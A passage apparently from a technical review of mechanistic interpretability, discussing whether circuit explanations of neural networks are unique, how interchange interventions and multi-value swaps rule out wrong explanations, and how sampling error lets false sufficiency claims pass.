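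They then searched for what the manual circuit had left out and added 63 combinations of attention head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 mistakes, these additions raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

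Some of the added heads carry information about the object one person gives to another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with its value from a matching prompt about a snack, the circuit went back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases where it had newly reproduced the model's mistake. The manual circuit had therefore left out real influences on the model's choice, despite its faithfulness of 0.96.

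If a network adds perfectly, a researcher could check whether the circuit matches the network on the questions with the smallest margins, or apply the test to a copy of the network saved before training finished.

### What one internal recording can add

Internal evidence can decide between explanations when outputs can't. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two noisy systems of binary units in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. The units feed back into each other in one system and form a one-way chain in the other. For any input, the output two steps later has exactly the same probabilities in both systems, so no number of these input–output trials can distinguish them.

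Recording a single interior unit is enough to distinguish the two systems. Each trial multiplies the odds in favour of the true system by about 1.2 on average, so the expected odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. But the experimenter has only two candidates, both fully specified in advance. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, evidence that ruled out one explanation could leave thousands of others.

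He and colleagues also show how sampling error lets false explanations pass. They tested claims that some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer to the name task on more than a given share of prompts. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of that share, the claim still passed 38% of the time when they estimated the share from 100 prompts, and 16% of the time when they used 2,000. Testing every prompt, where possible, avoids this problem.

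### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. The contradictory explanations of P and Q are equally good for predicting answers to XOR, but not for editing the network, because they differ on which neuron a researcher can safely overwrite.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this idea precise by treating an explanation as a simpler model that answers a stated set of questions about a network. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate, apart from trivial variations, answers those questions best. If several candidates answer every question perfectly, asking fewer questions can't single one out, because they will all still pass. The paper adds that people who believe a network has one true algorithm also need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

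A second reply is that many of the differing circuits describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition, and argue that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The reply fits the 44 neurons at frequency 14, where many circuits share one description, and partly explains why the clock and the pizza are less distinct than they first seemed. It doesn't resolve the conflict over P and Q, because those explanations concern the same neurons at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed to find such conflicts.

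Stricter tests could also reduce the number of explanations, but preferring the simplest one is not enough. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out an explanation. In the hand-built XOR network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are identical, so no measure of simplicity could favour one over the other.

Swapping several values at once rules out more wrong explanations. If we run the hand-built network on (0, 0) and copy in both $h_1$ and $h_3$ from a run on (0, 1), the algorithm with the OR in $h_1$ predicts an answer of 1, but the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The version with the OR in $h_2$ fails in the same way. Both explanations are wrong, even though they had perfect IIA when the test swapped one value at a time.

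The same argument applies to a trained network, Méloux and colleagues' second XOR network. There, the same formula had two perfect locations, which put the NAND in the same neuron but the OR in different ones. Copying both values from (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) under one location (a double swap) gives the first layer the same activity as copying only the OR from (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) under the other (a single swap). The network's output must therefore be the same in both cases, but the formula predicts a 1 for the double swap and a 0 for the single swap. Since the single swaps all passed, the double swap must fail. This holds whichever location is used for the double swap, so both locations are ruled out.

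Méloux and colleagues suggest other requirements, such as that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria at once. Compact proofs could be one of those criteria.

When several explanations pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

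Some useful claims don't require a unique explanation. To show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, a researcher needs to find only one such set, even if many others would also work. Using a method that limits the chance of accepting a false claim, He and colleagues tested 223 claims of this form on seven language models and established 220. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more work, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. They established both claims in six of the 16 combinations of model and task they studied, and so found the exact size of the smallest sufficient set without having to show that only one set had that size.
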